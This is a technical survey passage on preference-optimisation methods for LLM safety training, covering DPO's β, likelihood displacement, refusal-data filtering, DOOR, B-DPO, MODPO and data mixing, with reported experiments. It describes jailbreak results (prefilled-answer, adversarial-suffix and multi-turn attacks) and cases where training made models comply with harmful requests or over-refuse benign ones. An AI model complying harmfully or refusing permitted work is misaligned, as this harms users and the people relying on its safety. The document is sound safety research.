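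Both descriptions can be correct, because a higher β can move the model further in a short run and less far in a long one. The patch results fit a short run, but they include no drift measurement to confirm this.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 22,267 questions and found, in line with the conventional view, that a lower β produced more confident hallucinations, which are false answers the model gives with high certainty. When β fell from 0.20 to 0.05, their number rose from 1,595 to 1,701, and the model's stated probabilities matched its accuracy less well. The direction was consistent, but a fourfold change in β altered the count by only about 7%. The paper's own variant of DPO caps the margin, with a lower cap where the reference model is less certain, and with this cap β made no difference.

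### What a reported β tells a practitioner

A value of β means little without the loss it belongs to. In DPO, β multiplies the relative shift inside the loss. In Suan, it is the weight of a separate penalty, so 0.1 in one is not comparable to 0.1 in the other. IPO's coefficient sets a target for the shift, and halving the coefficient doubles that target. In SafeDPO, a mixed pair has half its maximum weight when the shift equals Δ/β. With Δ = 10, that shift is 100 at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 0.5. Raising β therefore weakens the later updates, which gives some support to the advice to use 0.5 for safety training. But it sets no upper limit on the shift, and readers cannot calculate Δ/β from a paper that reports β without Δ.

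Two runs with the same loss and the same β can produce very different margins. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes two rounds of DPO at β = 0.1. The average margin u reached only about 0.006 in one round, which lasted 24 steps, and 1.0 in the other, with nearly perfect accuracy on the training pairs. Dividing by β gives relative shifts of 0.06 and 10. Neither round stopped the model from complying with harmful requests, so a large margin on the training pairs did not guarantee safer behaviour.

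The choice of reference model also matters. The second stage of SACPO regularises towards the helpful model with coefficient β/λ, and the agent experiments in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise regularise each stage towards the model produced by the previous one. Small drifts at each stage can add up to a large distance from the original model.

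Developers can directly measure how far a model has moved by estimating its KL divergence from the reference model, using responses sampled from the trained model. Separate estimates for dangerous and ordinary prompts are more informative than a single average. A large change on dangerous prompts may be what safety training was meant to achieve, while a similar change on ordinary prompts is a reason to check for over-refusal and lost quality.

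## When training lowers the probability of the good answer

As the first worked example showed, the DPO loss can improve while the winner becomes less likely. This is common in real training runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the winners. Probabilities add up to one, so if the winner and the loser both become less likely, some other response must become more likely, and which response that is matters a great deal for safety.

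### Why one update can lower both

Almost every weight in a language model affects both responses of a pair. Let g_w be the gradient of log π(y_w | x), which is the direction in weight space that raises the winner's log-probability fastest, and let g_l be the same for the loser. A DPO update moves the weights along g_w − g_l. For a small step, and leaving out the gradient weight that multiplies all three lines, the log-probabilities change as follows:

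- winner: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l
- loser: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²
- winner minus loser: ‖g_w − g_l‖²

The last quantity is never negative, so the gap grows and the loss decreases. But the winner's probability falls whenever the overlap g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². The overlap tends to be large when the two responses are similar, because changes that make one more likely also make the other more likely. The overlap can't exceed the product of the two gradients' lengths, so the winner's probability falls only if the loser's gradient is longer. This can easily happen when the winner is already very likely, so its probability has little room to rise.

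β does not appear in the condition, and neither does the shape of the loss. They affect only the gradient weight. IPO and SafeDPO therefore have the same weakness as DPO for as long as they are widening the gap.

### An example with three words

Suppose a model has to say in one word whether it agrees with a harmful statement, and developers train it to prefer "No" to "Never". To keep the arithmetic simple, the model has a single adjustable number h, which measures how strongly it disagrees. Raising h by 1 adds 2 to the score of "Never", adds 1 to the score of "No" and subtracts 1 from the score of "Yes". Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The only way to widen the gap between "No" and "Never" is to lower h, and that helps "Yes". With β = 0.1, the results are:

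| Change in h | No (winner) | Never (loser) | Yes | u | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 27.9% | 3.4% | 68.7% | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| −2 | 5.2% | 0.2% | 94.6% | 0.2 | 0.598 |

The loss improves at every step, but the model ends up agreeing with the harmful statement. At the start, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for the preferred answer (g_w) and 1.2 for the rejected answer (g_l). Their overlap, g_w · g_l, is 0.24, which is larger than ‖g_w‖² at 0.04, so the preferred answer's probability falls from the first update.

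If training could adjust only a separate score for each word, it could only raise the probability of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for one-word answers in a model whose internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. In a real model, training also moves that representation, along the difference between the vectors for the two words. Whatever "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out, so the direction that remains may have little to do with refusing.

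They tried this on three models from 2024, training each with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1% on average. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 98% to 39%, and words including "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

These figures are the largest falls between any two points in training, and the change of meaning could be brief. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points by the fifth step, but by the twenty-fifth nearly all the probability had moved to other spellings of "no". Stopping early would have produced a model that answered "Yes", a change that a developer who trained for longer would hardly have noticed.

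### Training on refusals that produced fewer refusals

A second experiment was closer to ordinary safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and tried to make them refuse more often. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label.

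Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. After one pass of DPO with β = 0.1, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one published example, Llama wrote two nearly identical refusals to help with a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote the recruitment email afterwards.

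These models were trained only to favour refusals, with no helpfulness data, so they can't have become less safe in exchange for a gain elsewhere. IPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers as well.

### A similarity score that predicts the fall

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. At each token a language model computes a hidden embedding, a vector that represents the text so far. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over the winner and H_l the sum over the loser. Then

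CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This score has the same form as the condition for the preferred response's probability to fall, but uses embeddings instead of gradients. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

They tested the CHES score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the further the log-probabilities of its preferred responses fell. This pattern held across all five groups, and in the lowest-scoring group the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a measure, did not predict the fall.

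The raw CHES score partly reflects length. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, because nearly all embeddings point in broadly similar directions and a longer response adds more of them. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore normalised the score by response length. The normalised score ranked pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers above most pairs with one of each.

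They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 of some 370, and trained again. This time the refusal rate rose, and it rose more than when they kept all the data and added a term to the loss to favour the preferred answer. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but when they kept more than that, refusals fell again.

The log-probabilities of the winners complicate the explanation. The table shows their average change during training.

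| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO, 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO, human-labelled mixed pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

After filtering, the preferred answers still became far less likely, yet the models refused more often. The likelihood term made the preferred answers more likely but increased refusals less than filtering did. A drop in the preferred answer's probability is therefore a warning sign but a poor measure of harm. When a pair contains a refusal and a rejected harmful answer, moving away from the harmful answer probably shifts probability towards other refusals, which is harmless. When both answers are refusals, moving away from the rejected one can make the model less likely to refuse.

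This gives a reason, separate from margins and constraints, to prefer mixed pairs for safety training. It also points to a gap in SafeDPO, which discards pairs of unsafe responses but keeps pairs of safe ones, which may well be two refusals when the prompt is dangerous. Razin and colleagues did not measure helpfulness, so their experiment does not show how much filtering reduces it on ordinary requests.

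### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the winner to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(u) − γ · log π(y_w | x).

The new term adds γ‖g_w‖² to the change in the winner's log-probability. In the three-word example, the gradient weight starts at 0.05, so DPO lowers the winner's log-probability at a rate of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010, while the new term raises it at a rate of 0.04γ. Any γ above 0.25 therefore stops the initial fall in this example, but the best value depends on the model. Razin and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found that 1 worked best for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama.

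Unlike the DPO term, the likelihood term does not fade once the model ranks the pair correctly. It keeps training the model to imitate the winner, including its length and its mistakes. How much harm this does is hard to say, because few safety studies isolate the term. The nearest evidence concerns contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which combines a likelihood term with a preference loss that has no reference model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three older 7-billion-parameter models with it. Averaged over the models and four safety tests, CPO lowered the share of safe answers from 68.1% to 59.6%, whereas DPO raised it to 77.4%. General ability barely changed under CPO, averaging 48.9% on four tests, compared with 49.0% before training. Dropping the reference model may have contributed to the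 decline in safety, so the result does not show that likelihood terms are harmful in general.

### DPO-Positive: help only when the winner falls

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). It supports the winner only while its log-probability is below the starting value. Write a for the change in the winner's log-probability since the start of training and b for the change in the loser's. Ordinary DPO has u = β(a − b). DPO-Positive uses

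L = −log σ( β · (a − b − k · max(0, −a)) ),

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Take the two states from the first worked example that DPO cannot tell apart, with β = 0.1 and k = 5. If the winner has gained 2 and the loser has lost 8, the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.313. If the winner has lost 6 and the loser 16, the expression inside σ drops from 1 to −2 and the loss rises to 2.127.

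While the penalty is active, the winner's gradient is multiplied by 1 + k, so the winner's probability keeps falling only if the overlap exceeds (1 + k)‖g_w‖². In the three-word example, k must exceed 5 to stop the fall at the start. The penalty disappears once the winner is back at its original probability, so DPO-Positive pushes the model less strongly to imitate the winner than a permanent likelihood term does.

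There is little evidence on how DPO-Positive affects safety. It was developed because DPO did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and almost any displacement does damage. Razin and colleagues analyse losses of this type and show that a larger weight on the preferred response raises its probability, but their refusal experiments test only the plain likelihood term. The studies of the two remaining methods also leave DPO-Positive out of their comparisons.

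### Separating refusal from unlearning

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference, blame DPO's fading gradient weight, which can leave the refusal improbable even when it is well ahead of the harmful answer. Their method, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), replaces the single comparison with two separate losses:

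L = −log π(y_s | x, start of y_h) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log[π(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x)] ).

Here y_s is the safe response and y_h is the harmful one. The first term is SFT on the refusal, with a random number of opening tokens from the harmful answer included in the prompt so that the model learns to stop even after starting a harmful answer. The second term, negative preference optimisation, aims to unlearn harmful content by making the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model.

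The first term always has a weight of 1. The second term's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.5, it is about 0.013 once the harmful answer's log-probability has fallen by 10. Leaving aside the added opening tokens, the first update therefore goes in the same direction as DPO's, and the refusal's probability can fall at first. After that, only the push against the harmful answer weakens, so the refusal's probability can recover.

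A weighted version, W-DOOR, emphasises the tokens that turn a response into a refusal, such as "cannot". Each token's log-probability in the first term gets the weight

ω = ( π_safe(token) / π_ref(token) )^(1/τ),

where π_safe is a model already trained for safety, for instance with DPO, and τ = 5. A token that the safe model finds 32 times more likely than the reference model does gets a weight of 2, and one that it finds 32 times less likely gets a weight of 0.5.

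Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, both from 2024, on unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and a similar set. To preserve general ability, they gave 80% of the total loss weight to an SFT loss on ordinary instructions. The table shows attack success in three benchmark categories, accuracy on HellaSwag (a test of common-sense text completion) and refusals on XSTest. Each cell gives the percentage for Llama, then Gemma.

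| Training | Prefilled answer | Adversarial suffix | Multi-turn | HellaSwag | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 52.1 / 55.4 | 57.7 / 53.6 | 40.9 / 42.2 |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 51.1 / 50.5 | 56.4 / 51.3 | 39.6 / 40.0 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 | 56.4 / 47.8 | 45.6 / 43.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 48.9 / 52.5 | 56.5 / 50.4 | 40.7 / 40.7 |
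| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 57.3 / 50.7 | 44.0 / 44.0 |

Most of the improvement on prefilled answers comes from SFT with the added opening tokens, which is nearly the same task as the test. The unlearning term contributes more on adversarial suffixes, where DOOR cut attack success by about five points compared with SFT. Multi-turn attacks remained a problem for every method in the table. A published version of Llama did much better against them by using representation rerouting, a defence that alters the model's internal representations. It had 21.3% attack success and almost no loss on HellaSwag.

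On HellaSwag, a test of general ability, W-DOOR lowered Llama's score by only 0.4 points but Gemma's by 2.9. DPO lowered Llama's score by 1.3 points and Gemma's by 5.8. HellaSwag does not measure how well a model answers open-ended requests, so the full loss of helpfulness is unknown.

The study also observed displacement directly. Given the start of a harmful answer, the DPO model assigned the refusal a lower probability than the original model did. DPO still reduced the success rate of prefilled-answer attacks on Llama from 54.7% to 21.0%. In this experiment, which used training pairs of one safe and one harmful response, displacement probably limited the safety gain without reversing it.

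### Balanced DPO

Balanced DPO (B-DPO), which Zhao, Wang and colleagues released in March 2026, also gives the winner and the loser different weights. Its purpose is to prevent overfitting. They measure how closely the model connects a prompt with a response by an estimate of mutual information:

I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x).

H(y) is the model's average uncertainty about each next token when it sees only the response so far, and H(y | x) is the same uncertainty when it also sees the prompt. A large difference means the prompt helps a lot in predicting the response. Writing I_w and I_l for the two responses, the loss is

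L = −log σ( β · (ω_w · a − ω_l · b) ), with ω_w = 2 · I_l^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α) and ω_l = 2 − ω_w,

where a and b are again the changes in log-probability and α = 1.5. An additional factor keeps the overall gradient weight equal to DPO's. If I_w is twice I_l, the winner gets a weight of 0.52 and the loser 1.48. The response that the model already connects more closely with the prompt thus gets the weaker push.

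On unsafe prompts, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that the safe response usually had the higher mutual information. In those cases, B-DPO pushes the winner up less and the loser down more, the opposite of DPO-Positive. In the numerical example, the winner's probability falls once the overlap exceeds 0.35 · ‖g_w‖², whereas under DPO it falls only once the overlap exceeds ‖g_w‖². B-DPO should therefore make displacement more likely than DPO does on most unsafe prompts. The main results don't test this prediction because they include no log-probabilities for the winners.

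It still produced the safest models in the comparison. Training used 20,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and half of them had an unsafe prompt, a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. The table averages the results for Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The safety tests cover direct harmful requests (StrongReject and the unsafe half of XSTest) and two categories of automated attack. The general tests cover factual questions, school mathematics, robustness to altered text and a multiple-choice test of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

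| Training | Safe answers, four tests | General ability, four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 68.1% | 49.0% |
| DPO | 77.4% | 48.6% |
| SafeDPO | 75.1% | 48.3% |
| B-DPO | 82.9% | 48.7% |

On StrongReject, B-DPO raised Qwen2's share of safe answers from DPO's 84.0% to 92.0%, Vicuna's from 78.9% to 85.6% and Mistral's from 70.3% to 73.5%. General ability hardly changed on average, though every method that made Mistral much safer also lowered its multiple-choice test score by several points. The margins over DPO are probably somewhat overstated, because Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose α by its score on StrongReject, one of the tests they report. One attack category also has only 50 prompts, so two prompts account for a four-point difference there. On Qwen2, the weights alone raised the StrongReject score by only 1.3 points over DPO, and most of the eight-point gain appeared only when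 they were combined with the scaling factor.

If B-DPO does increase displacement, its results, like those of the filtering experiment, show that training on mixed pairs can make a model safer even while it lowers the probability of the preferred response.

### Degraded text and over-refusal

Lost refusals are the best-supported consequence of displacement, since Razin and colleagues restored them by changing which pairs they trained on. The link to degraded text is plausible but less direct. If both responses become unlikely, gibberish may become more likely. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a small safety patch with DPO alone reduced toxicity but sharply raised perplexity. When the patch was first trained by SFT on a safer model's answers and then with DPO, toxicity was low and the text stayed nearly as fluent as the safer model's.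 The paper did not track the probability of the winning responses, so displacement is only one possible cause of the higher perplexity, as it is of SafeDPO's decline at Δ = 50.

For over-refusal, the evidence is weaker still. In the experiment with two refusals per prompt, displacement made models refuse less, and Razin and colleagues tested no benign prompts. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that DPO's high refusal rate on XSTest may be related to a shift towards responses outside the training data. Their own results give little support to this. W-DOOR strengthens refusals directly, and it refused about as often as DPO, 44.0% against 45.6% on Llama and 44.0% against 43.8% on Gemma. They offer a simpler explanation for W-DOOR: some of the opening tokens added to its training prompts were harmless, so the model may have learned to break off innocent answers. (The original Llama's 40.9% is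 also about ten times the average that Cherednichenko and Klypa measured on XSTest after SFT, so the two studies can't be counting the same thing.)

Models trained with Suan refused far fewer benign requests than models trained with DPO. Suan's regulariser keeps the winner's probability close to the reference model's, but Suan also limits how far the loser's probability can fall and gives pairs different weights, and any of these could be responsible. A cleaner test would vary only the coefficient γ of a likelihood term, keep the pairs and β fixed, and record the winners' log-probabilities and refusals on benign prompts.

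## Mixing helpfulness and safety: data shares, loss weights and merged models

Developers usually collect helpfulness pairs and safety pairs separately, so they have to decide how much of the training goes to each goal. The simplest approach is to run ordinary DPO on both sets and minimise

L = γ · L_H + (1 − γ) · L_S,

where L_H is the average DPO loss on the helpfulness pairs and L_S is the average on the safety pairs. At γ = 1 the model trains on helpfulness alone, and at γ = 0 on safety alone. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, describe γ as either the sampling ratio of the two datasets or the weight on their losses. The two versions have the same average gradient, but in a real training run they can produce different models.

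### A data share or a loss weight

Suppose γ = 0.9 and each training step uses a batch of 64 pairs. If γ is a data share, a batch contains about 58 helpfulness pairs and 6 safety pairs, all with full weight. If γ is a loss weight, a developer might draw 32 pairs of each kind and multiply the average helpfulness loss by 0.9 and the average safety loss by 0.1. Both methods give the same expected update, but with a data share the safety part is averaged over about 6 pairs instead of 32, which makes it about 2.2 times as noisy.

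The two versions also use different amounts of safety data. Over 1,000 steps, the data-share version draws about 6,400 safety pairs and the loss-weight version draws 32,000. With a safety dataset of 10,000 pairs, the first makes roughly two-thirds of one pass and leaves some pairs unseen. The second makes more than three passes, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise the pairs. Gradient clipping can add a further difference, because the gradient from a batch that happens to contain many safety pairs may exceed the clipping limit when the gradient from an evenly mixed batch would not.

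Many developers never choose γ explicitly. They combine the two datasets and train on them in one pass, so the relative sizes of the datasets determine γ. With 260,000 general pairs and 20,000 safety pairs, γ is about 0.93.

In both versions, each goal's share of the gradient can change during training even though γ is fixed. The DPO gradient weight σ(−u) shrinks as the model learns a pair, and the model may learn safety pairs much faster than helpfulness pairs, or the reverse. If u has reached 3 on the safety pairs and 0.5 on the helpfulness pairs, their weights are 0.047 and 0.378. At γ = 0.5, safety then has about 11% of the total weight instead of half.

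The difference can be much larger in practice. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on one goal at a time in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average u reached 14.1 after training on harmlessness but only 0.6 after training on helpfulness. At u = 14, a pair has less than a millionth of its maximum weight. In a mixture of such data, the safety pairs would probably dominate early and contribute little later, whatever γ was at the start.

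### MODPO: adding scores instead of votes

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, put the weights inside the logistic function instead. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), aims for the model that maximises a combined reward γ · r_H + (1 − γ) · r_S, minus the usual penalty on drift. Let G_H be the winner's lead over the loser in helpfulness reward and G_S its lead in safety reward. By the DPO derivation, the optimal model has

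u = γ · G_H + (1 − γ) · G_S.

Solving for G_H and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model for the helpfulness labels gives the MODPO loss:

L = −log σ( (u − (1 − γ) · G_S) / γ ).

G_S comes from a reward model trained beforehand on the safety preferences, and the language model trains only on the helpfulness pairs. The term (1 − γ) · G_S is a margin like SafeDPO's Δ, except that its size depends on how much safer one response is than the other.

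The difference between weighting two DPO losses and using MODPO is clearest when the same pair of responses has both helpfulness and safety labels. Suppose 73% of annotators find harmful instructions more helpful than a refusal, which corresponds to a lead of 1 in helpfulness reward. The refusal leads by 10 in safety reward, so practically everyone calls it safer. The weighted DPO loss is lowest when σ(u) equals the weighted average of the two vote shares, while MODPO's loss is lowest when u equals the weighted average of the two reward gaps. The table gives the refusal's resulting lead on the scale of u.

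| γ | Weighted DPO losses | MODPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

At γ = 0.8 the two methods favour different responses. A share of votes cannot exceed 100%, so with weighted losses an extremely dangerous answer counts barely more than a moderately dangerous one. If the refusal's lead in safety were 20 instead of 10, the first column would not change visibly, while the lead under MODPO at γ = 0.5 would rise to 9.5.

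This advantage assumes many labels per pair. With a single label that favours the harmful instructions, the MODPO loss at γ = 0.5 is −log σ(2u + 10). The constant 10 nearly removes the pair's influence but does not reverse its preference, as with SafeDPO's margin without the swap. A model trained with MODPO therefore has to learn caution mainly from pairs in which the safer response was also the more helpful one.

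Zhou and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails with six values of γ from 0 to 1. In one setting, they used two existing reward models to relabel all the pairs and then score the trained models, which removed the noise of human labels. MODPO's frontier was at least as good as that of RLHF with a weighted reward, at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. MODPO tended to be more helpful and RLHF slightly more harmless, perhaps because refusing is a safe strategy that reinforcement learning can easily find. MODPO also outperformed both weighted DPO losses and averaging the weights of two DPO models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weighted DPO losses make training harder because the model learns from two noisy datasets at once.

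In the experiment with the original human labels, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the models, MODPO again had a better frontier than RLHF. MODPO needed 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. The frontiers appear only as plots, which leave out every result that was not on a frontier. The plots also include models saved at many points during training, so they show what each method can achieve when training is stopped at a good point.

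### Preference vectors: combining models after training

MODPO needs a new training run for each γ. P-SACPO had avoided this by averaging the weights of a helpful and a safer model. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, also combine models after training, but use differences between weights. Starting from the same SFT model, they train four models with DPO:

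- one on the helpfulness labels and one on the same labels reversed;
- one on the harmlessness labels and one on those labels reversed.

Subtracting the weights of the deliberately unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a helpfulness vector, φ_H. The other two models give a harmlessness vector, φ_S. The final model is

θ = θ_SFT + η_H · φ_H + η_S · φ_S,

where θ stands for all the model's weights. The coefficients η_H and η_S set the strength of each goal, and a developer can change them in seconds without further training.

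Liang and colleagues tested the method on three models from before 2025, using PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with both coefficients at 1. The first two columns are scores from the Peking University group's reward model and cost model, with the sign of the cost reversed so that higher is safer. GPT-4o estimated refusals on 817 benign questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Reward Soup averages the weights of two models trained with reinforcement learning, one for each goal. "Safe-first DPO" uses the helpfulness label when both responses are safe and the harmlessness label otherwise.

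| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals, benign questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% |
| Safe-first DPO | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful model. Its harmlessness score fell between those of the reinforcement learning methods and those of the single DPO runs. The comparison is only weak evidence against BFPO, because Liang and colleagues replaced its squared loss with a logistic one, and the squared loss is probably the source of most of BFPO's advantage over DPO.

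Liang and colleagues swept both coefficients on Llama 3.1 8B, first from −1 to 1 and then from 0.5 to 1.5. Between −1 and 1, the scores changed smoothly in the intended direction, and negative coefficients made the model less helpful or less harmless. When both coefficients were raised together, the scores peaked with coefficients near 1, which became the default. The finer sweep showed mild trade-offs, since more of one vector did not consistently improve the other score. Accuracy on common-sense questions stayed stable at moderate coefficients.

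The trade-off may be small because the vectors point partly in the same direction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.34 and 0.40 on the three models. This overlap is consistent with the helpfulness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, which sometimes favour the safer answer. The vectors might interfere more with a dataset in which the goals conflict more often.

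Liang and colleagues also argue that the reversed models are necessary. When they added only the changes from the two normally trained models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness, well below the full method. But the full method also adds longer vectors, so a fairer test would scale up the normal changes to match. If the normal and reversed changes have similar lengths, their reported similarity of about −0.7 makes each full vector roughly 1.8 times as long as the normal change alone.

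The results depended heavily on the underlying training method. For Llama 3.1 8B, vectors built from PPO models scored higher on both goals, at 2.47 and 5.93, so the scores alone would favour them, but the combined model refused about 70% of the benign questions.

### How much safety data, and of what kind

Merging and loss weights both take the data as given. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, instead vary how much safety data they add to about 260,000 general examples, and of what kind. They distinguish three kinds of harmful prompt:

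- Explicit harmful data mentions something dangerous or prohibited without a malicious aim. A user might ask about taking acetomorphine, another name for heroin, which sounds like the painkiller acetaminophen.
- Implicit harmful data has a malicious aim but contains no prohibited term, as with an insult or an attempt to draw the model into wrongdoing.
- Mixed-risk data has both.

The distinction matters because a model may not know that a substance is dangerous, or it may recognise the danger and answer anyway. Tan and colleagues argue that preference training can correct the second failure but adds little knowledge. In their experiments with Qwen2 7B, safety on implicit prompts levelled off after about 3,000 implicit examples. Safety on explicit prompts kept rising as they added up to 100,000 explicit examples, but never reached 90%. When they let the trained model look up information and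 check its own answer, its score on explicit prompts rose from 72.9% to 90.1%. This supports their explanation, although the self-check may have helped independently of the added knowledge.

They conclude that adding safety data does not steadily improve safety and can make a model "over safe", so that it refuses harmless requests. Their main results show a different problem. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 3,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and to 10,000 difficult prompts from the company's search app. General ability is the average score on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Each cell lists Llama 3 8B first and Qwen2 7B second.

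| Training | Safety share of data | Safe, WildChat | Safe, search app | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 80.6 / 65.8 | 53.8 / 54.5 | 67.3 / 79.5 |
| DPO, 20,000 safety examples | 7% | 90.3 / 84.7 | 70.9 / 69.9 | 67.3 / 79.3 |
| DPO, 60,000 safety examples | 19% | 95.2 / 90.5 | 77.6 / 76.6 | 59.8 / 71.0 |
| Selected data and token mask, 14,000 safety examples | 5% | 93.5 / 92.0 | 90.2 / 90.8 | 67.9 / 80.4 |

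Tripling the safety data made both models safer on these two tests and on a third, from BeaverTails, but general ability fell by 7.5 points for Llama and 8.3 for Qwen. The saturation that Tan and colleagues report therefore applies to one kind of prompt, not to safety as a whole. The main results omit refusal rates on benign prompts, so we cannot tell from them whether the larger dataset caused over-refusal. The run with 60,000 examples also used more training data overall, which may have contributed to the loss of ability.

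The last row combines two changes. Tan and colleagues selected 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed-risk examples. They also added a mask to the DPO loss so that the model trains only on the most informative tokens, which are those with above-average scores in the preferred response and those with low scores in the rejected one. A separate experiment on Qwen allows an estimate of each effect. With ordinary DPO on the 14,000 selected examples, the model answered 75.3% of the search-app prompts safely, nearly as many as with 60,000 examples, and its general ability did not fall. Adding the mask raised the safe share to 90.2%, so the mask produced most of the extra safety on this test, which was the hardest.

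Tan and colleagues recommend one explicit example for every 20 to 30 general ones, one implicit example for every 50 to 100, and one mixed-risk example for every 100 to 200. Safety examples would then make up about 4.6% to 7.4% of the data. These figures depend on what a developer counts as unsafe. Tan and colleagues count comments on politically sensitive events as unsafe, and some of the required "safe" responses are refusals to discuss those events.

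### MORA: when the prompt sets the ceiling

Research mixtures often contain far more safety data. Huang, Lin and colleagues, for example, used 10,000 helpfulness pairs and 10,000 safety pairs in their baseline experiments. They trained an SFT version of Llama 3 with DPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, a general helpfulness dataset. They used a Llama Guard classifier to assess answers to direct harmful requests and a language model to compare the helpfulness of answers to general instructions. In the mixed and sequential runs, the model first generated 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected the pairs from these.

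| Training | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO, safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO, both at once | 99.4–99.6% | 53.0–54.4% |
| DPO, one goal after the other | 97.5–99.8% | 34.4–46.4% |

Training for either safety or helpfulness alone harmed the other. Training for both at once made the model very safe and slightly more helpful than the SFT model, but lost most of the gain from helpfulness training. Training for one after the other left the model less helpful than it was before DPO. Sampling more responses did not solve the problem with either approach.

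Huang, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. If a user asks only how to make a bomb, the best safe response is a refusal, which cannot be very helpful. On pure safety prompts, over 30% of the model's responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 barely changed the distribution of scores. The model can therefore learn that safety means a short standard refusal. Ordinary helpfulness prompts do not correct this, because they give the model no reason to be careful.

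Their method, Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), rewrites safety prompts so that a single message contains a harmful and a harmless request. It has five steps:

1. Select safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is below 3.5 out of 5.
2. Combine each with a random harmless request, and let a language model write four natural-sounding versions.
3. Let the model being trained write eight responses to each version, then check their safety with a classifier and score their quality with a reward model.
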